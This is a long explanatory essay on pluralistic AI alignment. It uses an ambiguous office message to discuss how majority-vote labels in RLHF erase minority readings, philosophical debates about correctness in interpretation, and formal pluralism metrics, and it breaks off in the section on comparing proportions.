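# Aligning AI with many human interpretations when no single answer is correct

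## Questions with several sound answers, and systems trained to expect one

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) pointed out that most of this work assumes, usually without saying so, that there is a single target to align to. This assumption does little harm in arithmetic but more in questions that careful people answer differently, such as whether a remark is hostile, what a novel is about, how to read a clause in a contract or which of two policies is fair. Pluralistic alignment attempts to treat such differences as part of the goal.

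In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. By these definitions, many questions of interpretation have several reasonable answers and no correct one.

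In a hypothetical case, a colleague sends someone the message "Nice work, genius", with nothing before or after it. Of 100 people who read it, 60 take it as hostile sarcasm, 30 as friendly teasing and 10 as sincere praise. The recipient pastes it into a chatbot and asks what it means. What should the chatbot say?

"Hostile sarcasm" is the most popular single answer, but 40 of the 100 readers would reject it. The chatbot could instead ask who sent the message. It could also set out all three readings (which researchers call Overton pluralism), answer as a particular kind of reader would, such as someone who has worked with the sender for years (steerable pluralism), or give each reading about as often as people do (distributional pluralism). The last seems an odd way to treat one worried recipient, though it is what a researcher simulating a survey would want.

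### How a hundred readings become one label

A language model first learns to predict text, and further training then turns it into an assistant. Lambert's textbook on that further training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the basic recipe in three steps. First, engineers train the model to respond to users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two responses to the same request and asking which is better, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Third, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

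*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became the template. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for 33,000. The last step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs in place of the contractors.

Developers now combine this recipe with others. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two more sources of reward: automatic checks, which suit mathematics and code, and rubrics, which break quality into explicit criteria that a language model scores one by one. According to *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), preferences and rubrics are the two dominant training signals when nobody can verify the answer. People still do some of the comparing. Anthropic's system card for its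 2026 model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers.

Suppose a team sends "Nice work, genius" through this process. In the simplest setup, each labeller picks one of the three meanings, and the team records the most common pick as the gold label, the single answer treated as correct. Here the gold label is "hostile". The team discards the 30 and 10 picks for the other two meanings, so the record looks the same as it would if all 100 readers had found the message hostile.

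With comparisons the loss takes a little more working out. A common way to train a reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores r of two responses to the chance that a person prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose 60 people choose response A, "hostile sarcasm", and 30 choose response B, "friendly teasing". Another 10 find neither right but have no third option, so they are left out. If the training data keep all 90 votes, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is ln(60/30), about 0.69, which still reflects the 30 votes for B. If the team first merges the votes by majority, the data record only that A won. A split of 60 to 30 then looks the same as 90 to 0, and fitting that one record alone would push the gap up without limit.

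Even the trace may have little effect in the final step, which rewards the model for giving the top-scoring response every time. In Sorensen's example of picking a random number, annotators find 7 the most random-looking choice, and models trained on their preferences almost always pick 7.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how reward models handle real disagreement among annotators. They obtained the individual votes behind two preference datasets and found that annotators diverged on more than 30% of the pairs, mostly for reasons other than error. On one dataset, with responses rated from 1 to 5, they trained a reward model on merged scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average where annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.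 Training on every individual vote shrank these gaps, but the models still did not distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones, so keeping the votes seems necessary but not sufficient.

Minority readings can also be lost earlier. The same dataset, HelpSteer2, was first released without the items on which annotators disagreed most. Other large preference datasets use one annotator per item, as Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) note in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. Even so, over thousands of similar messages, single labels would still be split among hostile, teasing and sincere in roughly the right proportions, whereas a majority vote among many readers would label every message hostile.

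Testing often assumes a single correct answer too. Because human ratings are slow and expensive, developers often use an automated judge, a language model that rates another model's outputs. Anthropic (2026), for instance, uses one Claude model to grade how evenly another handles paired political requests. To check a judge, evaluators usually collect several human ratings per item, merge them into one gold label and count how often the judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice. If the gold label differs, a judge that reasonably reads "Nice work, genius" as friendly teasing gets the same zero as one that picks an answer at random and misses.

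For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation. Three believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still produced a single gold label for each, because the next stage of the work needed one.

### Four sources of disagreement

A split of 60, 30 and 10 says nothing about why people split, and the right response depends on the reason.

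Some of the disagreement may be due to mistakes. One of the 10 people who chose sincere praise may have clicked the wrong box or missed the word "genius".

**Ambiguity** arises when readers have too little context. The same message is likely to be teasing if the sender is an old friend who has just watched the recipient lock himself out of his car, but not if the two are rivals for a promotion. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a post with a reclaimed slur, which nobody can judge to be hate speech or not without knowing who wrote it.

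Unlike ambiguity, **vagueness** remains even when readers have more context. Two readers may know the sender well, hear the same mild needling, and still disagree about whether it amounts to hostility, because the word "hostility" has no exact boundary. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) treats both ambiguity and vagueness as features of the text, usually not as defects in the measurement, and describes merged labels as a "statistical compromise" detached from how any individual reads.

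The remaining disagreements come from differences in **values or background**. Khurana and colleagues give the example "I hate boomers". Readers understand the sentence but disagree over whether boomers are the kind of group that hate speech can target.

Other researchers use different categories. Harvey and colleagues list five sources, using "ambiguity" only for unclear instructions and "impossibility" for items that contain too little information. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) finds that earlier schemes are largely specific to one domain. The four categories here are a working tool, and a single message can fit all of them at once.

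It helps match each cause of disagreement to a remedy. A team should discard mistakes. When a question is ambiguous, the system should ask the user to clarify or give an answer with conditions attached ("if you two are close, then..."). When it is vague, the honest answer may be a matter of degree. Differences of values are harder to handle. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions here too, and a strict enough definition of hate speech would make annotators agree about "I hate boomers", but only because whoever wrote the definition had already taken a side.

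Teams that don't examine why annotators disagree tend to assume the annotators made mistakes. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay many annotators. Disagreement on that scale was more likely due to unclear instructions or items that no one could have settled.

Interpretive diversity is the variation that remains once mistakes are removed, when people read the same item differently and each reading is sound. Researchers who study labelling usually call it "human label variation", which avoids the suggestion in "disagreement" that somebody must be wrong. In practice, it is hard to separate from error. One check is to ask the same person again some weeks later, since a considered reading should be more stable than a slip. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000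 in the main archive of language-processing research.

### Why these targets are hard to test

A test of factual knowledge compares answers with a key. "Nice work, genius" has no key, so an answer about its meaning can only be compared with readers' interpretations. Agreement among readers is a weak substitute for a key, because people can make the same mistake or follow a bad instruction in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with the method, noted that its comparisons had no "unambiguous ground truth" and that labellers who understood the task similarly and tried to be consistent still disagreed significantly.

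The method of judging also affects the result. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, both by scoring it against a rubric and by choosing the better of two documents. They had built three levels of quality into the documents beforehand. The pairwise choices recovered the intended order well (an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect), but the rubric scores recovered it poorly (0.150). Without the built-in levels, nobody could have told which method was wrong, because each in effect defines quality in its own way. It is not obvious how to build such levels into interpretations of an office message.

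A forced choice also hides which other answers a reader would accept. The 100 readers each picked one meaning, but many of the 60 might agree, if asked, that teasing is a fair reading too. When annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed items they had labeled differently, they often accepted the other labels as equally correct. They had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside these merely apparent disagreements, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Guerdan and colleagues call the full list of ratings that a person finds reasonable a response set. In their test on online comments, the usual gold-label check could pick an automated judge that performed 34% worse than one chosen by taking response sets into account, although they had to assume how the raters' single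 picks mapped onto sets.

The result also depends on who is consulted. If we draw three of the 100 readers at random and use their majority answer as the gold label, it is hostile about 65% of the time, teasing 21% and sincere 3%. In the other 11%, all three readers differ. This variation comes from chance alone, because the pool is fixed. Now suppose the pool consists of 50 people who know the sender, of whom 15 say hostile, 28 teasing and 7 sincere, and 50 strangers, of whom 45 say hostile, 2 teasing and 3 sincere. The totals are still 60, 30 and 10, but a model that reproduces them exactly represents neither group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, therefore want every claim of success to name its human reference, the people whose judgments define it. Ouyang and colleagues named theirs, writing that they had aligned their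 model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves.

A model that calls a message "hostile" on one run and "teasing" on the next could be reflecting a real division among readers, or it could be answering at random. Wu and Bodhwani note more generally that a wide spread of outputs may come from genuine disagreement or from "unsupported uncertainty". Counting answers over many runs helps distinguish the two, since a split of 60, 30 and 10 looks quite unlike an even three-way split. Including messages that people agree on helps more. If all 100 readers take "You are useless and I want you off this project" as hostile, a model that still reads it as sincere praise one time in ten has learned to vary its answers without learning much about how people interpret messages.

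Anyone who wants a chatbot to handle "Nice work, genius" well therefore has to settle three questions. The first is whether a correct reading is the one the sender meant, the one most readers would choose, or any that a careful person could defend. The second is how to specify the target precisely enough that a model could fail to meet it. The third is who decides whose readings make up the hundred and whether ten of them are enough for a reading to count.

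## Philosophical arguments about correctness in interpretation

Sixty of the hundred readers call "Nice work, genius" hostile and forty do not. This much disagreement among careful readers does not show that there is no fact about what the message means. Even if there were no such fact, it would not follow that all readings are equally good. Philosophers of law, literature and language have examined both inferences, mostly with richer examples than an office message.

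Disagreement about a question does not show that it has no right answer. People still argue about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but nobody concludes that there is no right answer. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, uses this example to open a defence of right answers in law. Interpretation is a harder case because it is less clear what a right answer would describe.

### Right answers without proof

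Dworkin imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. The community is split over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilege. Few of the legislators thought about the question when they voted, and they are now evenly split too, so the judge can't settle the case by counting opinions.

Dworkin thinks the question may well still have a right answer. The main obstacle is the assumption that a claim can't be true if nobody can prove it to every rational person once all the hard facts are known. He calls this the demonstrability thesis. Hard facts are physical facts and facts about what people do, think and feel. Anyone who thinks these are the only facts will accept the thesis, so Dworkin tries to find another kind.

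His example is a group of Dickens scholars who discuss David Copperfield as if he had been a real boy. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it. The question of whether David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth then has no answer, because Dickens neither said so nor ruled it out. Under looser rules, they may also assert a claim that fits what Dickens wrote better than its denial does, because it better explains why David acts as he does. Most of the interesting questions then have answers. Competent scholars still disagree about some of them, but they can follow each other's arguments and rank them roughly by plausibility. The question of David's blood type still has no answer, since nothing in the novel makes one type more likely than another.

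Dworkin thinks law resembles the looser game. A claim of law is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it better than its opposite. The quality of a justification depends on both how much of the settled law it fits and how good it is as political morality. Dworkin expects genuine ties to be "so rare as to be exotic" in a mature legal system.

A sceptic can answer that the scholars merely have trained responses. Dworkin strengthens this objection by imagining a machine that predicts each scholar's opinions about David from blood chemistry alone. If it worked, nobody would need facts about the story to explain what the scholars believe. He replies that the scholars would still have the same reasons for their opinions. The claim that no scholar's reasons are better than another's is itself a claim within the game, and by the game's standards it is usually false. This is a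 good reply to someone who thinks the scholars should stop arguing, but it gives less support to the view that every dispute has a right answer. For that view, Dworkin relies on there being a great deal of material that an interpretation must fit.

By Dworkin's test, the right reading of "Nice work, genius" is the one that makes best sense of everything else the two colleagues have written and done. With a long email thread to draw on, there probably is a right reading. Without that context, the question becomes more like asking for David Copperfield's blood type, which the novel gives no basis for answering. So even Dworkin, a determined defender of right answers, offers little support for giving the message a gold label in isolation and much more for having a chatbot ask to see the thread.

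The literary critic E. D. Hirsch argued in *Objective Interpretation* that a text represents what its author determinately meant. He accepted that evaluation can't be removed from criticism but denied that this entitles critics to misread texts. His book *Validity in Interpretation* separates a text's meaning from its significance, which is the importance it takes on for someone. By this standard, the message means whatever the sender meant. If the sender meant it as friendly teasing, the 60 readers who read it differently are wrong, and so is any gold label made by majority vote. The recipient's distress is part of the message's significance rather than its meaning.

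Hirsch argued that authors can mean only what their words can convey to someone else, so a sender who typed "Nice work, genius" cannot have meant that the printer is broken. This was his answer to the worry that authors could make words mean whatever they choose. He quotes Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice that "glory" means "a nice knock-down argument" because he has decided that it does.

It is harder to say why readers should pursue the author's meaning at all. Hans-Georg Gadamer held that readers always understand a text from their own place in history, and Hirsch accused him of allowing relativism. *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* calls the accusation unfounded and turns the criticism on Hirsch's own idea of objective meaning. Hirsch did make some concessions. Gordon (1980), reviewing his work, reports him as holding that readers must choose what to look for, because they cannot deduce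 it from the text. Public Discourse quotes his later remark that this choice "belongs to the domain of ethics".

The concession is more useful here than the theory, because it lets us separate choosing a question from answering it. Someone who reads a colleague's message and wonders whether the colleague dislikes him is asking what the sender meant, and that question has a factual answer. A moderator applying a harassment rule may care more about how a reasonable recipient would take the words. The two can reach different answers without either misreading the message.

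### Several admissible readings, and some wrong ones

H. L. A. Hart, Dworkin's predecessor at Oxford, thought that general words cannot settle every case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called this the open texture of rules, meaning that a rule has a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones it does not settle. The Oxford Philosophical Society's *Members' Day*, a background sheet on Dworkin, locates the difference between the two men in their treatment of these doubtful cases, which Hart left to the judge's discretion.

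Dworkin objected that judges do not write as if the law gave no answer. Those in the majority argue that one side has the better case, and any dissenters argue the same for the other side. Hart's reply appeared in 1994, after his death, in a postscript to the book. He thought that courtroom rhetoric encourages the idea that the law always has an answer, and he saw no need to take it at face value. Judges have to rule for one side, but a chatbot usually doesn't have to choose.

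Hart's account addresses only part of the problem. Open texture is a kind of vagueness, so his account helps decide whether a remark whose tone is known falls under a rule against "hostile" messages. "You are useless and I want you off this project" is in the core of the term, and a reader who denies that it is hostile is wrong. Needling between colleagues may fall outside the core. But the hundred readers mostly disagree about which of three things the sender was doing, and clarifying the word "hostile" would not settle that.

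In *Rightness and Reasons* (1993), Michael Krausz defends multiplism about interpretation in general. This is the view that some objects of interpretation have more than one ideally admissible interpretation, whereas singularists hold that every object has exactly one. *The Conflict of Interpretations and the Limits of Pluralism* takes a similar middle position on literature, arguing that critics have legitimate disagreements but that some readings are "wrong, not simply different".

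A singularist can reply that two critics with incompatible readings must be interpreting different things. For example, one may be interpreting a novel as its first readers knew it and the other as it reads today, and the singularist would say that each of those objects has a single right interpretation. This is sometimes true, and Krausz agreed that interpretations compete only if they share an object. But the reply doesn't fit well when two people are looking at the same three words. Krausz also made the multiplist's position easier to defend by requiring interpretations to be admissible instead of true. Good but inconclusive reasons can support two incompatible claims, even though both claims cannot be true.

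Multiplism also shows why the second inference fails, that without one right answer every answer is equally good. Suppose we rank readings by how well the evidence supports them, and allow that some pairs cannot be ranked against each other. Hostile sarcasm and friendly teasing may be such a pair. Sincere praise may rank below both, because it does little to explain the word "genius". "The sender is resigning" ranks below all three. No reading then ranks above all the others, but none ranks above either of the first two. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order, and it is all that a multiplist needs. By this standard, the chatbot should present the first two readings and leave out the others, or at least mark them as weaker.

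### Correct from where the reader stands

Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes that he isn't. Both know the paintings and have thought about them. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines the situation precisely: one person believes a proposition *p*, another believes not-*p*, and neither has made a mistake. Most people think that such cases exist, at least in matters of taste. Two innocent-looking principles seem to rule them out:

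- It is true that *p* if and only if *p*.
- It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.

Suppose Olivia believes that Matisse is the better painter and Felicity believes that he isn't. If he is better, Felicity believes something untrue, so she has made a mistake. If he isn't, Olivia has made one. Either way, one of them is at fault, and since the proof doesn't depend on anything about painting, it applies to every disagreement.

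Some philosophers accept the proof but argue that the mistaken side need not be at fault. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, holds that in at least some of these cases one side believes something false although both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends a similar view even for people who have all the relevant information. Kölbel finds it puzzling that someone with all the evidence and no flaw in their reasoning could still be wrong. The office message doesn't raise this puzzle, because its readers have only three words to go on and a sensible guess from three words is often false.

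Another response is that Olivia means only that she prefers Matisse, so she and Felicity do not really disagree. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, rejects this approach because it fails to account for disagreements about taste. If "apples are delicious" meant "apples taste good to me", two people arguing about apples would disagree no more than one who says "My name is John" and another who says "My name is not John". Defenders of the approach are called contextualists, and some reply that people in a conversation share a standard of taste and argue about that standard. But people also disagree across conversations. MacFarlane disagrees with his ten-year-old self, who thought fish sticks delicious. The hundred readers also disagree, though they never spoke to one another. Cappelen and Hawthorne (2010), in *Reply to Lasersohn, MacFarlane, and Richard*, object that relativists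 attack a straw man here and ignore more sophisticated versions of contextualism.

Kölbel keeps the disagreement and changes the second principle. He proposes that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true *in one's own perspective*. Olivia and Felicity can each believe something that is true in her own perspective, so the proof no longer works. People can still be mistaken. Someone disgusted by anchovies would be wrong to believe they are tasty, because they are not tasty in that person's perspective. Someone who ranks one film star above another because he has forgotten what the other looked like has made a mistake by his own standards, much like a reader who overlooked the word "genius".

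In MacFarlane's version, truth depends on the context from which someone assesses a claim. MacFarlane says in *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity* that the practical difference from contextualism is in what speakers must take back. For example, a parent who says before a birth that the baby might be a boy should retract the claim after a girl is born, even though it was reasonable to make. The same would apply to a recipient who says that the message is probably hostile and later learns that the sender writes to all his friends this way.

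MacFarlane asks whether two people still disagree, or just talk past each other, when a claim is true for one and false for the other. He points out that one person accepting what another rejects is not enough for disagreement. If someone says at two o'clock that Joe is sitting and someone else denies it at three, they are not disagreeing. He answers that people like Olivia and Felicity do disagree because, from any single standpoint, their claims cannot both be accurate, so anyone judging between them can side with at most one.

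That establishes that there is a disagreement but leaves its purpose unclear. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never gives either side a reason to change its mind. This is an odd result for a sender who meant to tease and learns that 60 people heard an insult. Baker, in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, adds that relativists struggle to explain why faultlessness has limits even in aesthetics. A related worry is that people would stop arguing if nobody had to be wrong. Kölbel replies that languages contain both subjects on which we expect agreement, such as the number of chairs in a room, and subjects on which we don't, such as chocolate ice cream, and that children learn which is which as they learn to talk.

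The message raises both kinds of question. Whether it went too far may well depend on the standards of the person judging, and on that question a relativist would call a reading correct if it holds up from that person's standpoint. But what the sender had in mind is the same no matter who asks.

### Disputes that do not end

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes an imaginary sport, something like skittles, with no points, no judges and no end of season. The champions are whoever plays best. One team relies on speed, others on direction or spin, and each has supporters who call it the true champions and try to convert everyone else.

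Gallie thought that "art", "democracy" and "social justice" work like "champions". People use such a word to credit others with an achievement that has several parts. They can rank these parts in different orders of importance, and the achievement can take new forms that nobody could have predicted. People who use the word also know that others contest their use of it, and they have some grasp of the others' criteria.

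Gallie answers the objection that the teams' dispute is only a muddle, with one team trying to be best at fast bowling and another at straight bowling. He replies that all the teams learned by imitating the same exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose play everyone accepts as the way to play, but weigh its features differently. The objection would be correct if the teams had no shared exemplar.

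He also had to explain how people can argue rationally when no principle can decide the matter. He describes a wavering supporter who switches to another team after it gives one superb performance. The same performance shakes the loyal supporters of the team he leaves, and fans of more distant teams at least take notice. People can recognise the force of evidence even when it does not convert them.

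"Fair" meets Gallie's conditions well when people dispute which of two policies is fair. "Hostile" does not, because it credits nobody with an achievement. But many workplaces require messages to be "respectful", and that word does meet the conditions. One colleague puts politeness first, while another thinks that only people who respect each other can safely be rude. Gallie would expect each reading to start from examples both colleagues accept and to answer the rival reading instead of dismissing it. He hoped that people who recognised a concept as contested would argue better, because they would see their critics as permanently useful. He admitted that they might instead give up on argument and attack those who disagree. His response, that evil men want quick victories anyway, is not very reassuring.

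John Rawls offered a more general explanation in *Political Liberalism* (1993), arguing that careful, well-meaning people disagree because of the "burdens of judgment". Evidence is complex and conflicting. People weigh the same considerations differently, use vague concepts, and judge in light of their own experience. There are often different kinds of considerations on both sides of a question, and no society has room for every value. Several of these burdens affect the hundred readers. For example, someone whose last manager said "Nice work, genius" shortly before firing people will read the phrase with that experience in mind.

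Brian Barry objected in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) that Rawls's argument needs scepticism, because it succeeds only if people become less certain of their own views. Rawls denied this, saying that people may go on believing they are right, but they should not assume that everyone who disagrees is careless or dishonest, and they should not use state power to impose a view that others can reasonably reject. In practice, anyone who decides whom to consult must also decide who counts as reasonable.

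In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin traced the disagreement to values themselves, arguing that liberty, equality and other real goods conflict and that no common scale ranks them in every case. Critics called this relativism. Berlin answered that values differ from a preference for coffee over champagne, which needs no defence, because people can understand and criticise values they do not share. He also thought that human beings can intelligibly pursue only a limited number of values.

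The standard from Rawls and Berlin applies to how the chatbot treats other readings of the message, and does not settle what the message means. The chatbot may favour one reading, but it should not suggest that people who hear an insult are thin-skinned or that people who hear a joke are naive.

### Counting readers instead of judging the message

Gallie's fans disagree about who plays best, but he allows that they can all agree on which team are "the effective champions", meaning the one with the largest and loudest following at the moment. Similarly, AI researchers who disagree about the verdict "The message is hostile" can agree that sixty of these hundred readers called it hostile, which is a statement about people and is either true or false. Anyone who doubts it can recount the answers or ask another hundred readers. If the readers are a random sample from a large population, the margin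 of error at the usual 95% level is about 10 percentage points either way for the 60%, and about 6 for the 10% who called the message sincere praise. In Dworkin's terms, how the readers interpreted the message is a hard fact, because hard facts include facts about attitudes.

A pluralistic target is testable in large part because the model predicts the distribution of verdicts rather than a single verdict. If a model predicts an even three-way split, a researcher can show that the prediction is wrong without deciding what the message means.

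However, the two statements are not interchangeable. Kölbel rejects several translations of "Matisse is better", including "The standard of taste of my group rates Matisse above Picasso", which is a second-order claim of this kind. He imagines believing on Monday both that Matisse is better and that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after some research, he no longer thinks Matisse is better. He now regards his earlier belief about Matisse as false, but his belief about his own preference was true, since he did prefer Matisse on Monday.

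The same test shows that calling the message hostile is not just a way of stating how many readers call it hostile. At first, 60 of 100 readers call it hostile. After they see the rest of the thread, which turns out to be between old friends, 90 call it teasing. Most of those who called it hostile would take that back. They would have no reason to do so if they had only been stating the count, because the original count is still true.

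An accurate count is therefore compatible with any of the readings being the best supported. It gives a reader who thought hard about the message the same weight as one who missed a word. A chatbot that replies "about 60% of people would find this hostile" has told its user something true. That may be all he needs if he is about to forward the message to his team, but it is rather weak evidence about the sender's attitude if he is wondering whether to be hurt.

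Collecting response sets instead of single picks would recover some of the missing information. Dworkin's scholars can tell when their opponents have genuine reasons, and Gallie's fans can recognize a good performance by a team they don't support. If nearly all of the 60 see a good case for teasing and almost none see one for praise, the difference in support between the two minority readings is larger than the 30-to-10 split suggests. These answers would also be opinions, and a whole group can be wrong about which reasons support a reading.

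### Three recent arguments about AI

In *Doing AI Differently*, a white paper from the Alan Turing Institute, Hemment, Kommers and colleagues (2025) think that the output of AI systems, now largely language and images, has more in common with the documents that humanities scholars study than with equations. Much of it has no clear ground truth, so ordinary benchmarks don't work. They want AI with "interpretive depth", which can represent several valid perspectives instead of seeming to speak from one all-knowing viewpoint. One of their examples is software that listens to medical consultations and writes them up. Because it may lose or distort the patient's story, they suggest that patients review and annotate the transcripts.

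This is close to Krausz's multiplism as a research programme, and it requires specifying which perspectives are valid. The white paper calls for ways to evaluate interpretive depth but does not supply one. It describes the work as high-risk because much of interpretation resists formalisation, and it warns that systems with a better grasp of culture could also manipulate people more skilfully. It also relies on the claim that model performance was stagnating, which has not held up well, though the argument about interpretation does not need that claim.

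Researchers first treated human label variation in training data as noise to remove and later as a signal that could improve models. Xu and colleagues argue that they should treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. They exclude errors, which they define as labels people give for invalid reasons.

The exclusion requires somebody to decide which reasons are invalid, and that is a judgment about the readings themselves. Missing context is another problem for their view. If 60 readers call the message hostile only because nobody showed them the thread, the split reflects ignorance more than values, and it is hard to see why anyone should preserve it for its own sake. Gallie wants to keep rival views alive because they improve one's own, which treats them as a means. Berlin gives better support for valuing variety in itself, but only where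 the readers differ over values. Xu and colleagues make a stronger case with their example of a court, which issues one binding decision and records the dissents, preserving disagreement while acknowledging that somebody had to decide.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, extend the argument to all labelled data, including measurements. In one of their cases, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. They then regrouped the same pixels into five broader classes, and a new model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what it is for. A team choosing a rover landing site might need all 14 types or might manage with five. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing results on each.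 For "Nice work, genius", one ground truth could record what the sender meant, another how most recipients would take it, and a third whether it breaks a given rule.

One objection is that facts make some labels right or wrong, and two of Högberg and colleagues' own examples support it. A catalogue of Martian craters counted an impact as "fresh" only if there were images from before and after it. Högberg and colleagues note that some fresh craters were therefore probably labelled "not fresh". This is possible only if a crater's age does not depend on its label. In a well-known mushroom dataset, the compilers classed every species of unknown edibility as "poisonous", and Högberg and colleagues ask whether this introduced errors.

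Högberg and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that different choices would have produced a different ground truth. This is true, but it shows only that people choose the question, not that they also choose the answer. It therefore does not justify the "therefore" when they call the process "contingent, and therefore subjective". If one of those mushrooms is harmless, the label "poisonous" is wrong, whatever anyone decided about the dataset. A label that records what the sender of "Nice work, genius" meant can also be wrong, and the sender may be able to say so. But the sender's word does not settle whether the message was disrespectful, and colleagues who know all the facts may still disagree about that.

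## Formal definitions of a pluralistic target

After choosing which question to ask about "Nice work, genius", a researcher still has to specify what a model must do to answer it well, precisely enough that a model could fail. Researchers usually start from the three forms of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues formally defined in 2024.

### Three definitions, and whose judgments they refer to

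**Overton pluralism** requires a response to include every reasonable answer to a question x and nothing else. Sorensen and colleagues call the set of reasonable answers, W(x), the Overton window, after a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If all three readings of the message are reasonable, a chatbot fails if it offers only "hostile sarcasm" or if it adds "the sender is resigning".

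**Steerable pluralism** requires a list of attributes, such as a culture, a school of thought or a single value. For each attribute, the model must be able to give a response that is consistent with it or follows from it. Some attributes, such as a strict ethical framework, may allow only one verdict on a dilemma. But if the attribute is a group of people, its members may disagree, and the model must then also meet one of the other two targets.

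**Distributional pluralism** requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. For the hundred readers, that means "hostile" on 60% of runs, "teasing" on 30% and "sincere praise" on 10%.

A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A model that reproduces the readers' proportions exactly still gives only one reading in each reply. If it instead lists all three readings every time, there are no proportions to compare with the readers'. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions.

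These definitions leave open whose judgments count, so Wu and Bodhwani add the human reference as a second choice. It can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. For distributional pluralism they write the target as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in group g who give that answer. The same survey data can supply several targets, such as a national average and an estimate for people over 60, and a model can meet one without meeting the other.

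Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a human reference clearly enough to classify. Four of those dealt with Overton pluralism, all using a whole population as the reference. They found no eligible work about the views that a particular country or subgroup would consider defensible.

### Counting views

Wu and Bodhwani use two fractions to assess an Overton-style response. O_H is the set of views that the reference people support, and O_M is the set of views in the response.

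Coverage = (number of views in both sets) / (number of views in O_H)

Validity = (number of views in both sets) / (number of views in O_M)

Coverage is the share of people's views that the response includes, and validity is the share of the response's views that people support. A response that gives only "hostile" has a coverage of 1/3 and a validity of 1. A response that lists all three readings and adds "the sender is resigning" and "the sender wants help" has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 3/5. If only coverage were scored, a model could raise its score by listing everything it could think of. Evaluators also have to merge paraphrases, or "mockery" and "sarcasm" would count as two views.

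It can be hard to tell whether a response includes a view. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) leaves this judgment to the people who hold the view. Its formal definition counts a view as covered if most of its holders feel that the response represents them, but its calculation instead requires their average rating to be at least 4 out of 5. If five holders give ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, most of them feel represented, but the average is 2.8, so the view counts as missing.

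Plain coverage gives every view in the window the same weight. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also define a weighted version, which weights each view by the number of people who hold it. On a question about gun control, they found six views. A response that covered only the largest, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33, unweighted and about 0.66 weighted. For the office message, the score of a response that gives only the "hostile" reading rises from 0.33 to 0.60. Weighting reduces the penalty for leaving out a very rare view, but it also lets a chatbot ignore the sincere praise reading and still score 0.90.

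Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, object that coverage always improves as a response adds views, even though a longer answer is harder to read and one group may approve of it less once it includes another group's case. The objection holds for coverage as a formula, but less clearly for Poole-Dayan and colleagues' calculation, because people may rate a long response lower if their view appears only near the end.

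### Comparing proportions

A distributional target needs a measure of how far the model's proportions are from people's. The simplest is total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum, over all answers y, of |P(y) − Q(y)|

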